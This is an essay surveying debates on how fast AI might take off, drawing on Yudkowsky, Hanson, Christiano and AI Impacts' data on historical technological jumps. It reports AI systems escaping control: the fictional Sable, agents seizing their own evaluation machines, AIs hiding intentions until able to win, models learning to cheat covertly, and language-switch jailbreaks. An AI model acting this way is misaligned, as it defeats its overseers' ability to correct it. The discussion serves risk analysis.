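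Hanson's thousands of small insights fit the average model better than the product model. Which model suits AI depends on what AI still lacks. AI systems already write software and prove theorems, so they clearly don't need one missing part before they can do anything useful. But a single weakness, such as being unable to work for weeks without supervision, could still keep them from doing a whole job, and removing it could change a great deal at once.

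Computers can also be in place before anyone finds a method that uses them well, which AI researchers call a hardware overhang. If a new method needs a thousandth of the computing power, anyone who has it can run a thousand times as many copies on the machines they already own, without waiting for more to be built. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI finds the better method by rewriting its own software, and also buys or steals time on other people's machines.

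The philosopher William MacAskill, who is much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, agrees that the order matters. In a comment on Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that it would have been good if researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field of AI, had found methods as efficient as the human brain. Computers were so weak then that progress would have had to wait for better ones, and he considers progress in hardware slower and easier to control than progress in software. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that progress would have sped up before anyone had thought about how to control it.

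Copying and speed would matter even if the method never improved again. Training each human expert takes decades, but once one AI can do the expert's job, a second needs only the computing power to run it. Yudkowsky argues that from the invention of farming to the invention of computers, people could reinvest their gains in almost anything except their own brains, which they could not enlarge, speed up or rewrite at a low level. An AI could do the equivalent of all three, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than ours.

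Copying a mind and speeding it up both have limits. In Yudkowsky's "fizzle" case, millions of copies of John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one, so each tenfold increase in copies adds the same amount. Similarly, if a project is half thinking and half waiting for experiments, a mind that thinks a hundred times faster finishes it only about twice as fast.

The later steps of Yudkowsky's scenario depend heavily on experiments going well. Once the AI has used up the available computers, it works out how to predict the shapes of proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the results to build molecular factories and then faster processors. AlphaFold, a specialised program, has since predicted protein shapes well without setting off an intelligence explosion, so that step did not require a runaway AI. The harder steps, in which untested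 designs work almost immediately in the physical world, remain speculative.

These mechanisms could reinforce one another. For example, a missing part might arrive when there are already enough computers to run millions of copies, and the copies might then speed up research. However, none of these mechanisms has a stated probability.

### Proofs of possibility and base rates

Hanson asked what would make UberTool's plan believable. Yudkowsky replied that the company's invention would have to be on the scale of "animal brains, human brains, farming, and industry", then said that farming set too low a standard. In another comment, in his debate with Hanson, he asked what distinguished Engelbart from the two earlier times something had taken over the world, by which he meant the first life and human brains. He expressly left out farming and industry.

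Yudkowsky used these two cases to show that takeovers can happen. One takeover is enough to show that, however many inventions did not lead to one, but it doesn't show how often to expect them. To estimate that, a forecaster needs a base rate, the share of comparable cases that turned out a certain way. Yudkowsky denied that any past event was similar enough to AI to supply one, and he wanted forecasters to reason from causes instead.

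Hanson answered in a post of 19 November 2008, "Abstraction, Not Analogy", objecting to the charge that he was arguing by analogy. He said that all forecasters ignore most details of a case and keep the few they think matter, and that analogy and causal modelling are just two of many ways to do this. *[SEQ RERUN] Abstraction, Not Analogy*, a later summary, says that such simplifications succeed or fail depending on whether they capture the important details. Hanson took his simplifications from the economics of innovation and growth, which many researchers had tested over decades. He argued that, in those terms, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar to one another and to the coming of machine minds. Yudkowsky preferred to describe all these events in terms of optimization, roughly the power to search for and find good designs.

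In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky told Hanson that he should not be surprised to have communicated less than he thought, and the two never settled the matter. Hanson was right that his position rested on more than a loose resemblance between AI and a plough. But the decades of testing behind it covered only economies whose innovators had ordinary human brains, so no growth model based on that record can show what happens when innovators can redesign themselves. Yudkowsky's alternative has even less evidence behind it. Neither of the two takeovers he cites left a direct record of its speed, and neither began inside a civilisation that was watching for it.

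In 2013, Yudkowsky proposed that each side of the debate write down how much extra thinking power it expected from a given investment of thinking power, and which historical observations would prove it wrong. He presented this as an open problem. Opponents are still frustrated that the argument is hard to pin down. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that critics of their AI company, Mechanize, had given them no standard argument to respond to.

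### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky restated his case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). His co-author, Nate Soares, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want governments to stop the race to build one. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a broadly sympathetic review, objects that they often omit the condition about present methods.

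The threshold in the book is different from the one in the Chicago reactor. Steven Adler, in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains it as a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals, and "after", when it must never try to kill everyone because it would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, and the ideas have to work after it on the first attempt. An AI could cross this threshold slowly, so the argument doesn't seem to need a jump in ability.

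Some reviewers think the argument needs such a threshold anyway. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, wrote that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and hardly tries to justify it, which she considered a serious omission. If AI improves continuously, she argued, people can learn from weaker systems and will have more than one try. She traced some of the book's proposals to the same unstated assumption, including international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024. The leading developers use tens of thousands for a single training run. Such a low limit fits the belief that an AI could improve its own code until the number of chips hardly mattered. After an earlier version of her review, Yudkowsky told her that he did not think his arguments depended on fast takeoff.

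Collier also recalled that Yudkowsky had once expected AI to spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein. AI has spent years there. Yudkowsky's expectation was one of the few checkable predictions from the threshold view, and it was wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called the delay a major source of hope but still expected the period to last years rather than decades.

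In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms defended the book for MIRI. He agreed with Yudkowsky that an intelligence explosion is at least somewhat likely, but said the book had shown him that the argument doesn't need one. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid that people have detected late and have only one chance to deflect. Earlier experience with spacecraft would help, but a miss would still be irreversible. Likewise, he argued, failures with weaker AI teach people about a related but probably easier problem.

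The argument then moved to the story that fills the middle of the book, in which a company called Galvanic leaves a new AI, Sable, to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable realizes that it wants new skills, works out how to get around its training, and then escapes and defeats humanity. In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded that she had been wrong to say the book needs a classic intelligence explosion. But she maintained that the book does need a radical break between Sable and earlier systems, since Sable acquires the ability and desire to escape in a single night.

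Another commenter denied that there was a break. According to the book, AI models had already had similar thoughts in 2024, and Sable differs from its predecessors through three engineering advances combined in one training run. The commenter thought that about three large advances also separated GPT-4 from GPT-5, but admitted to skipping the models in between. Skipping those models weakens the comparison, because people could learn from them. Bensinger, also defending the authors, said that they based the overnight run on the behaviour of o3, an OpenAI model that had just attempted a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI. He added that they had AI progress stall at around the human level to show that the danger does not depend on a feedback loop.

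Collier's deeper complaint was that the story is "a parable, not an argument". The book contrasts the AI's "deep capabilities" with the "shallow tricks" that people use to contain it, and she objected that using these adjectives assumes the outcome. A story can show that a disaster is conceivable, but not that every safeguard must fail. The commenter had better evidence, some of it from the book itself. In 2022, for example, companies trained their chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and two years later users could still get around this by asking in Portuguese. Collier found this evidence more persuasive than the story, though she noted that supervision has often worked too. A record of partial failures is evidence of a serious risk but not of the certainty in the book's title, and Collier had said that she would accept a book arguing for an unacceptably high chance of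 extinction.

Mowshowitz reports that MacAskill's review made similar objections, finding the fiction and parables a distraction and claiming that the book relied on a discontinuity. Mowshowitz shrugged off the first objection and answered the second by saying that the book's authors are very clear that it doesn't. MacAskill does expect AI to speed up its own development. His best guess is that, once AI does all the work of AI research, a year will bring three to five years of progress at the current rate, and he gives a 10% to 20% probability to much larger surges in progress. He rejects the idea that a gradual approach to superintelligence would be of little value. He hopes that people could use each generation of AI to help them control the next.

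Bensinger replied that nobody should count on gradual progress. He cited Paul Christiano, who probably did more than any other researcher to popularise the expectation of smooth progress. But in 2018 Christiano gave a sudden takeoff a 30% chance, and in 2022 he said that losing a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics might move him to 50%. He then lost the bet. These are one person's guesses, but they show that even he considered a jump quite likely.

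Bensinger also thought that smooth progress would not help much. He imagined a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. But the general's good behaviour while he is too weak to win is little evidence of what he will do once he can. Only the general's side grows stronger in this example, whereas MacAskill expects people to gain AI helpers at every step as well. For him, the outcome therefore depends on whether those earlier AIs are trustworthy.

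## The view that fast growth is dangerous even without a jump

People can use one generation of AI to control the next, as MacAskill hopes, only if they can trust the first one and have enough time to find its faults. Some researchers therefore accept that AI may improve smoothly but deny that this makes it safe, because it could still improve too fast for anyone to keep up.

### What Christiano called slow

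In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Doubling in eight years takes growth of about 9% a year, doubling in four takes 19%, and doubling in one takes 100%. At 3% a year, which he treated as normal, doubling takes about 23 years. So even in his slow version, the economy grows six times as fast as usual before the final acceleration. In the fast version, growth goes from 3% to 3,000% a year without a period at 30% in between.

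AI Impacts compared this definition with Bostrom's, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff counts as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

Christiano reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the finished one, and that a slightly worse superhuman AI would be almost as useful. He thought AI that could produce 50% growth would probably come years before AI that could produce 100%. That would give policymakers time to understand AI and respond, but only a few years, and the world would be changing so quickly that they could easily fail unless they had prepared.

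The researcher Tom Davidson, who modelled a takeoff of this kind, thinks "slow" is the wrong word for it. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, compared it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than its neighbours but skiing down would still be dangerous. Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

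World output may also give little warning. As *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out, AI could improve gradually and still have no major effect on the economy until it was almost able to transform it. Suppose AI makes up 0.1% of the economy, and its output quadruples every year while the rest of the economy stays the same size. Total output grows 0.3% in the first year, 1.2% in the second and 4.7% in the third, which could pass for an ordinary boom. Growth in the next three years is 18%, 61% and 152%.

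The AI part of this economy grows at a constant rate throughout, yet the takeoff isn't slow by Christiano's definition. The first four-year doubling ends almost exactly at the five-year mark, about six months after the first one-year doubling has begun. (The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins, or the definition would exclude almost nothing: an economy that doubles in one year has normally also doubled over the four years ending then.)

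### What Christiano said in November 2026

Christiano gave three public lectures in November 2026, shortly after joining OpenAI's board, but he was speaking only for himself. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By this he meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thought the chance would be roughly even if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could. He presented this as a personal judgement because he knew of no quantitative model or reference class that could supply a number.

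Christiano gave shorter-term estimates in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He thought the risk of a takeover in that year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

Much of his concern was that risk assessment and governance were probably too immature for anyone to notice problems in time and respond properly. He also worried that someone might steal a dangerous AI that its developers had held back, or the methods for building it. He therefore wanted developers to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quoted him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now".

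Christiano also said that the most obvious error in his past predictions was expecting slower progress (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). His expectations had recently changed further because AI was doing so well at research in mathematics and computer science, and because AI progress appeared to have roughly doubled in pace within a year. He saw very little chance that the transition to superintelligence would look smooth.

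The scenario to which he now gives a one-in-three chance would probably be a fast takeoff by his 2018 definition. World output is nowhere near doubling every four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output soon doubled in a single year, no four-year doubling would have come first. That could happen even if AI abilities had improved smoothly throughout.

### How fast is too fast

For safety, it matters less whether growth is smooth than whether people can notice changes, test their effects and respond in time. If a quantity doubles every *d* months and a response takes *T* months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) before the response is complete.

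Suppose a legislature needs two years to pass a law on AI. A quantity that doubles every year grows fourfold in that time, and one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, though neither curve has a jump. If people first need six months to notice the problem and six more to test it, the whole response takes three years. Over that period, the first quantity grows eightfold and the second 512-fold.

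An engineer who can fix a fault in two months is in a much better position, because in that time the first quantity grows 12% and the second 41%. A company may be able to manage a rate of progress that would be far too fast for a parliament.

These factors measure growth in a chosen quantity, which may not be growth in danger. If that quantity is computing power, for example, and an AI's abilities rise only with the logarithm of computing power, a law written for older systems may still work fairly well. Legislatures can also respond faster, by passing an emergency law in weeks or by writing rules in advance that apply once an AI passes a certain test.

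The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark uses a similar standard when he defines the singularity as the period in which science and technology advance faster than humans can make sense of them. He believes it has already begun, and cites research that is mostly automated as an early example. His standard is easier to meet than the response-time test, because people can sometimes control what they don't understand, for instance by switching it off.

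Any institution would struggle to keep up with a much faster pace of change. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI that could do the work of human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. In his interview with Patel, Christiano discussed the possibility of ten years of AI progress happening in one. At that pace, a law that took two years to pass would take effect after twenty years' worth of progress at the earlier rate.

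### Learning from accidents

Tegmark raises the same problem with his example of the fire extinguisher, which people invented only after many mistakes with fire. In VentureBeat's *Physicist Max Tegmark on the promise and pitfalls of artificial intelligence*, he describes a race between the power of a technology and people's wisdom in managing it.

Learning from accidents works only if people survive the early ones and have time to use what they learn before a worse one happens. Tegmark is mainly concerned with survival. In a passage from his book quoted by Overcoming Bias, he gives this as the reason society invests more in the safety of nuclear reactors than of mousetraps. Fast growth also threatens the second condition, having time to use the lessons. A wood fire today burns much as it did thousands of years ago, so an extinguisher that works on one fire will work on the next, but a safeguard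 designed for this year's AI might fail on next year's.

Critics answer that smooth growth gives people warnings and practice. An AI safety textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of jailbreaks, ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. Developers who discover one can fix it in the next version, and in a slow takeoff they could keep doing so. In a fast takeoff, they might have to fix every such fault before releasing a system too powerful to modify safely afterwards. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during a takeoff is more useful than time before it. If so, an early start could be safer than a late one, provided the takeoff is slow.

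People have already had some of this practice. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face and ended up in control of the computers running their own evaluation. In his introduction to Christiano's lectures, Rob Wiblin says a takeover attempt would follow almost the same course, except that these agents did not treat humans as obstacles or try to take over completely. A critic can point out that everyone survived and that developers can now guard against similar attacks. Christiano fears that humanity could not recover from such an incident if the AI were several generations more capable. Mowshowitz expects many people to doubt this, and lists ways such an incident could end better. For example, the AI might secure a high score and have no further goal, or people might notice the problem while they could still reverse it.

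In comments on Christiano's essay, published in Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky gave two reasons why warnings might not help. One was that people often fail to act on them. Christiano had predicted that everyone would probably be "freaking out" before incredibly powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky replied that Covid had come in fairly predictable waves, yet rich countries had not rushed to build more vaccine factories and American regulators had kept to their leisurely pace. But regulators also authorised the first Covid vaccines within about a year of the outbreak, far sooner than usual. Governments can respond faster when a threat is obvious, but even a year would be too long in the scenario that worries Christiano.

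Yudkowsky's other reason was that an AI's behaviour can change suddenly while its abilities grow smoothly. Like the general in Bensinger's example, an AI might behave well only until it could win, and Yudkowsky thought a small gain in its ability to hide what its actions mean could be enough to change its behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of that meaning would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect its operators to catch it, but a slightly better AI that could hide all of it might act at once.

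This possibility weakens the critics' answer, but it requires an AI that plans patiently and knows how well it can hide. The Hugging Face agents were caught, which suggests that at least some systems misbehave before they can conceal it. However, people can count only the cases they have caught. Wiblin adds in the introduction that AI models punished for cheating in training sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Developers who correct the faults they see could therefore be training a system to hide its faults, so practice helps only if they can tell a fixed fault from a hidden one.

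### Smith's doubts about the explosion debate

The economics writer Noah Smith argued in November 2026 that people were spending too much effort on whether an intelligence explosion is coming. He did not see why an explosion would be more dangerous than the rapid progress already under way, or how anyone would tell the two apart. He said that in about three years AI had gone from being unable to add two numbers to solving problems too hard for all human mathematicians combined, and that nobody counted this as an explosion. He expected steady progress to make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

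He also questioned whether smooth improvements in AI would have smooth effects on the economy. A technology often has little effect until it is good enough to be worth adopting. Productivity then rises quickly, but briefly, in the places that adopt it. Smith cited research on electrification and computer-controlled machines as evidence of these local surges. This evidence does not show that the whole economy would surge at once, since industries may adopt a technology years apart.

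If Smith is right, showing that no explosion will occur is not enough to show that people are safe. But he did not conclude that developers should slow down. He argued that if an explosion is possible, it will happen, and that halving the rate of progress might only delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Preventing it would take a complete halt, which he considered impossible because the competitive advantages of better AI are too great. He also did not think research on controlling AI could keep up with an explosion once it began.

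A delay of two to five years would matter more than Smith allows if institutions used it well. Slower progress also means that less changes during each response. If the quantity in the earlier example doubles every eight months instead of every four, it grows eightfold instead of 64-fold while the legislature works. Smith's argument is stronger when growth keeps accelerating. If the last stage of an explosion would have taken six months, halving the pace stretches it to a year, which is still too short to pass a law that takes two years. Any benefit would have to come from what people did with the extra time before that stage, such as making the security improvements that Christiano wants.

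In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, gives about a 20% chance that an explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both think that even a 20% chance calls for a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if such a plan would require a global treaty.

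## What the history of fire and later technologies shows

Unlike a forecast about 2029, the critics' claim that no earlier invention let one group outpace all others can already be checked against evidence. For fire, the evidence is burnt bones, baked clay and two small pieces of mineral. For later technologies, researchers have measured how far each new record exceeded the previous trend.

### Using fire, keeping it and making it

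People can benefit from fire without knowing how to make it. They can search for food on ground that a wildfire has cleared, or carry burning wood home and keep it alight until it goes out. Only people who can make fire have it whenever they want. Archaeologists struggle to tell whether people made fire or collected it, because a hearth looks much the same either way.

Some of the best early evidence of fire use comes from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa, where a layer about a million years old holds burnt bone, stone and sediment, and ash that still lies where it formed. Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, also reported burning in an older layer about 80 centimetres below. They shone blue light on white and grey bones of small animals and looked at them through a red filter, which makes burnt bone appear to glow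 while unburnt bone stays dark. They then compared the results with infrared spectroscopy, an established test for burning. All 32 of the white and grey bones from the older layer tested as burnt by both methods. The results differed for a few bones in the younger layer, where 26 of 39 tested as burnt by spectroscopy and 21 by the blue-light method.

Magnetic traces in the sediment date the older layer only to between 1.79 and 1.07 million years ago, though the stone tools and animal remains suggest a date near the early end of that range. A wildfire is unlikely to have reached so deep inside a cave, so somebody probably carried the fire in. But most of the small bones came from the prey of barn owls, whose pellets covered the cave floor, so the bones are evidence of a fire but don't show that people cooked or ate there. Marin-Monfort and colleagues think that early humans could probably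 only collect fire from wildfires, bring it home and tend it until it went out.

Older claims from open-air sites in Kenya, from about 1.5 million years ago, are harder to defend. At Chesowanja, lumps of baked clay lay among stone tools and animal bones, but *The discovery of fire by humans*, a review of the archaeology, finds it difficult to rule out a natural fire nearby. At Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, about 780,000 years ago, people repeatedly lit fires in what the excavators interpret as hearths. Nobody has found tools for striking sparks there, according to Science News' *Neandertals mastered fire-making tools 400,000 years ago*, so these people may have taken fire from natural sources instead of making it.

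Traces of fire stay rare for a long time after that. In a 2011 review of European sites, the archaeologists Wil Roebroeks and Paola Villa concluded that people had moved into the cold north without using fire habitually. They used it regularly only from about 300,000 to 400,000 years ago. *Man the Fat Hunter*, a study of human evolution in the eastern Mediterranean, similarly concluded that *Homo erectus*, a species that first appeared nearly two million years ago, used fire at a few sites but not habitually. The earliest clearly structured hearth, at Qesem Cave in Israel, is about 400,000 years old, according to *Home Is Where the Hearth Is*.

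This pattern may partly reflect what archaeologists can detect. In *Hidden signatures of early fire at Evron Quarry (1.0 to 0.8 Mya)*, Stepka, Azuri and colleagues (2022) found chemical signs of fire at an Israeli site that had no visible signs of it. If other old sites hold similar traces, habitual fire use could be older than it looks.

The first strong evidence that people made fire comes from Barnham, a former clay pit in Suffolk, England. A team led by the British Museum reported it in *Nature* in December 2025. In 2014 the excavators found flint that heat had shattered, which a natural fire could explain. Three years later they found bits of iron pyrite, a mineral that sparks when struck against flint, but it might have been there naturally. In 2021 the archaeologist Nick Ashton noticed a patch of reddened clay. Chemical analysis suggested that the sediment had reached more than 700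 °C several times, and a geological survey showed that pyrite is extremely rare in the area, so somebody had probably brought it there. Dennis Sandgathe, an archaeologist who is generally sceptical of such claims, told Science News that this was "a pretty compelling argument".

The people who made fire at Barnham about 400,000 years ago were probably early Neanderthals. Davis explains in *Earliest fire-making dating back 400,000 years unearthed in Suffolk, England* that this is an inference from a skull of about the same age at another English site, since Barnham has produced no human fossils. They were fairly clearly not our own species, which was then evolving in Africa.

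Before the discovery at Barnham, the oldest evidence of people striking fire from pyrite came from Neanderthal sites in northern France, only about 50,000 years old. Pyrite breaks down in humid air, as *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis* points out, so people could have made fire throughout the intervening 350,000 years even though few of their tools survive. Alternatively, people may have invented fire-making and then lost it, which Marie Soressi, an archaeologist at Leiden University, thinks is highly possible because the population was so sparse.

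### The cooking hypothesis

The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that cooking helped produce *Homo erectus*. Cooked food yields more energy and takes less work to chew and digest. A species that ate it could manage with smaller teeth and a shorter gut, and could use the energy it saved to support a larger brain. *Homo erectus* had smaller teeth and a larger brain than its ancestors, and Wrangham takes these changes as signs that it cooked.

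The difficulty is that bodies seem to have adapted to cooking at least 700,000 years before the first secure trace of a cooking fire. *Burn Selection*, a review of how burn injuries shaped human evolution, dates the anatomical signs of a changed diet to about 1.7 to 2 million years ago and controlled fire in caves to about one million. The older layer at Wonderwerk could close most of this gap if it is about 1.8 million years old, but would hardly narrow it if it is nearer to 1.07 million.

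Even the early date would not settle whether cooking shaped *Homo erectus*, because natural selection will shorten the gut only if much of a population eats the easier food much of the time, and fire in one cave does not show that. If people began to use fire habitually around 400,000 years ago, cooking came far too late to explain *Homo erectus*, though it may have helped brains to grow later. Meat, and stone tools to cut and pound it, could also have reduced the work of chewing. Wrangham's supporters can reply that traces of small campfires rarely survive for a million years, so anatomy is better evidence than the absence of ash. That is reasonable, but the hypothesis then relies for evidence on the same anatomical changes it is supposed to explain.

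If Wrangham is right, the use of fire reinforced itself in one respect, because cooking supported larger brains, and people with larger brains could manage fire better and get more out of it. This is the closest fire comes to meeting the second premise of the runaway story. But the loop ran at the speed of natural selection. Assuming 25 years per generation, about 56,000 generations passed between 1.8 million and 400,000 years ago.

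### Whether anyone took over with fire

The use of fire seems to have developed in stages rather than as a single invention. Several hundred thousand years separate the earliest secure evidence of its use from the pyrite at Barnham, and nobody knows who made the discoveries in between or how many times people had to make them again.

No group seems to have kept fire to itself. Katharine MacDonald and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that traces of fire become much more common around 400,000 years ago across Africa and western Eurasia, among different human populations. They inferred that people learned from one another, which would mean that neighbouring groups met often enough, and tolerated one another well enough, to pass on a skill. Several groups may instead have worked it out separately, and archaeologists have not settled which happened. Either explanation would mean that no group had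 a lasting monopoly.

The archaeological record counts against a lasting takeover by the first fire-users, but it is too coarse to rule out brief local ones. Dates for this period can be wrong by thousands of years or more. A band that used fire to drive its neighbours off good land for ten generations would leave nothing archaeologists could now recognise.

Much later, modern humans spread through Europe and replaced the Neanderthals. Both had fire, but some researchers had proposed that modern humans succeeded partly because they used it more extensively, for example to manage the landscape. In *Testing the Hypothesis of Fire Use for Ecosystem Management*, Daniau, d'Errico and Sánchez Goñi (2010) checked this using microscopic charcoal from two deep-sea cores, drilled off Iberia and France, that cover 70,000 to 10,000 years ago. They found that burning rose and fell with the climate, with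 no major disturbance when modern humans arrived. This gives no support to the idea that fire decided the outcome, though charcoal from the sea floor cannot show how skilfully people used their hearths.

Fire did give humans a great advantage over other species. It kept predators away, let people live in colder places and made more kinds of food worth eating. *Early evidence of fire in south-western Europe*, which reports on fires about 400,000 years old in a Portuguese cave, calls it "a powerful defensive and offensive tool". No other animal learned to make fire, so the advantage lasted. This fits Grace's explanation of why humans overtook other species but not one another, since neighbours could copy the technique or steal a burning branch, while other animals could not. Any lesson about AI drawn from fire therefore depends on whether those left behind could copy the advantage.

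### How AI Impacts counted jumps

In 2009, Grace claimed that no invention had produced a jump large enough for a takeover, but she had no survey to support this. AI Impacts later conducted one, the *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), which covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from building height to the strength of chess programs.

The researchers began with inventions that they or others thought might have caused a jump, and offered a bounty for suggestions. For each invention, they chose a measure, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could clean in a day, and collected past records. They judged whether earlier progress had been linear or exponential, and compared each new record with the value the trend predicted.

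In AI Impacts' own example, the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress, and since five years have passed, the machine is 95 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts counted anything over 10 years as a discontinuity and anything over 100 as a large one. It called a discontinuity robust if, in its judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly fell outside it.

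The researchers found 88 discontinuities, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Some events set records on several measures at once, so those 14 came from only ten events:

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
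| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ship | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of the longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
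| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Grace (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that much of the data was at least somewhat unreliable. She would not be surprised if better data changed one or two entries on the paper's list, but she would be surprised if it added or removed more than three.

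### The first nuclear weapons in numbers

The jump in explosive power illustrates the method and how much its results depend on its assumptions. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of it. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* treats gunpowder as the earliest explosive and lists it in the year 800 with a rating of about 0.5. Hexanitrobenzene, the most powerful chemical explosive by weight before the atomic bomb, is listed in 1942 with a rating of 1.85. The record rose 3.7-fold in those 1,142 years, which is one doubling every 605 years if growth was exponential.

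The bomb called "Fat Man", which the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, rates about 4,500. That is roughly 2,400 times the previous record, or about 11.25 doublings. At 605 years per doubling, that increase would have taken about 6,800 years, but it came only three years after the previous record. If anything, the comparison slightly understates the jump, because the bomb's weight includes its casing and mechanism, while the figures for older explosives count only the explosive material.

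Fitting a straight line instead of an exponential curve to the same data puts the bomb about 3.8 million years ahead of the trend. Both fits show that the bomb was far beyond the old trend, but the number of years depends heavily on the curve. It also depends on how slowly explosives had improved before, because after a thousand years of almost no progress, even a modest advance equals centuries of improvement at the earlier rate.

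Grace (2015) pointed out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that this jump is separate from Yudkowsky's argument about the Chicago reactor. AI Impacts attributes the jump in power mainly to the fact that atomic nuclei hold far more energy than chemical bonds. The bomb is therefore good evidence that a newly discovered physical effect can overturn a trend, but it is no evidence that a feedback loop can. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that only a few years before the bombs were dropped, physicists did not generally think them possible.

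Explosives kept improving quickly after the first nuclear weapons. By 1960, according to Grace, the best nuclear weapon was about 5 million times as effective as TNT for its weight. Effectiveness by weight had doubled another ten times in 15 years, while a single doubling had previously taken six centuries.

### The same bomb by cost

The first atomic bombs show no clear progress in cost per unit of explosive energy. AI Impacts estimated that building one more bomb in 1945 would have cost about $335 million in 2014 dollars, based on what an airman told an admiral just before take-off. With a yield equal to 20,000 tons of TNT, that is $16,800 a ton. Spreading the whole project's $20 billion cost over the nine bombs built by 1946 gives $111,000 a ton. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate with the same explosive energy had cost about $5,600.

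These figures favour conventional weapons because they leave out the cost of casings and other parts of ordinary bombs. The researchers consider the evidence weak and conclude only that nuclear weapons were probably not surprisingly cheap. Weight may matter more than price when a single aircraft has to carry the bomb, and tracking only dollars per ton would have missed one of the largest jumps ever measured.

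Before the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was a ship that took over a week. For a short message, the cable was more than two thousand years ahead of the trend. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace calculated that at that rate a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The cable also stopped working after about a month.

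Sixteen of the AI Impacts trends tracked a product feature that was useful but not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Those trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. The researchers suggest that when people care a great deal about something, they search hard for small improvements and usually find them, which keeps progress smooth. Hanson's locomotives would be an example. If that explanation is right, a jump on some narrow test of AI should worry people less than a jump in how much useful work AI can do.

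### Which cases got into the sample

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large and robust jump. The researchers had picked trends in which they expected to find jumps, so this share is not a reliable estimate of the chance that any given technology will jump. AI Impacts (2019) says it had no formal procedure for choosing cases and expects the set to be heavily skewed. The researchers present their result as a loose upper limit.

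A less selective check gives a lower figure. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies and found apparent big jumps in 12. If a third of those held up under closer study, about 4 of the 50, or 8%, would contain a large and robust jump. The essay says even 8% may be too high. Because the one-third share is a guess, the figure is better evidence of the size of the selection effect than of the true rate.

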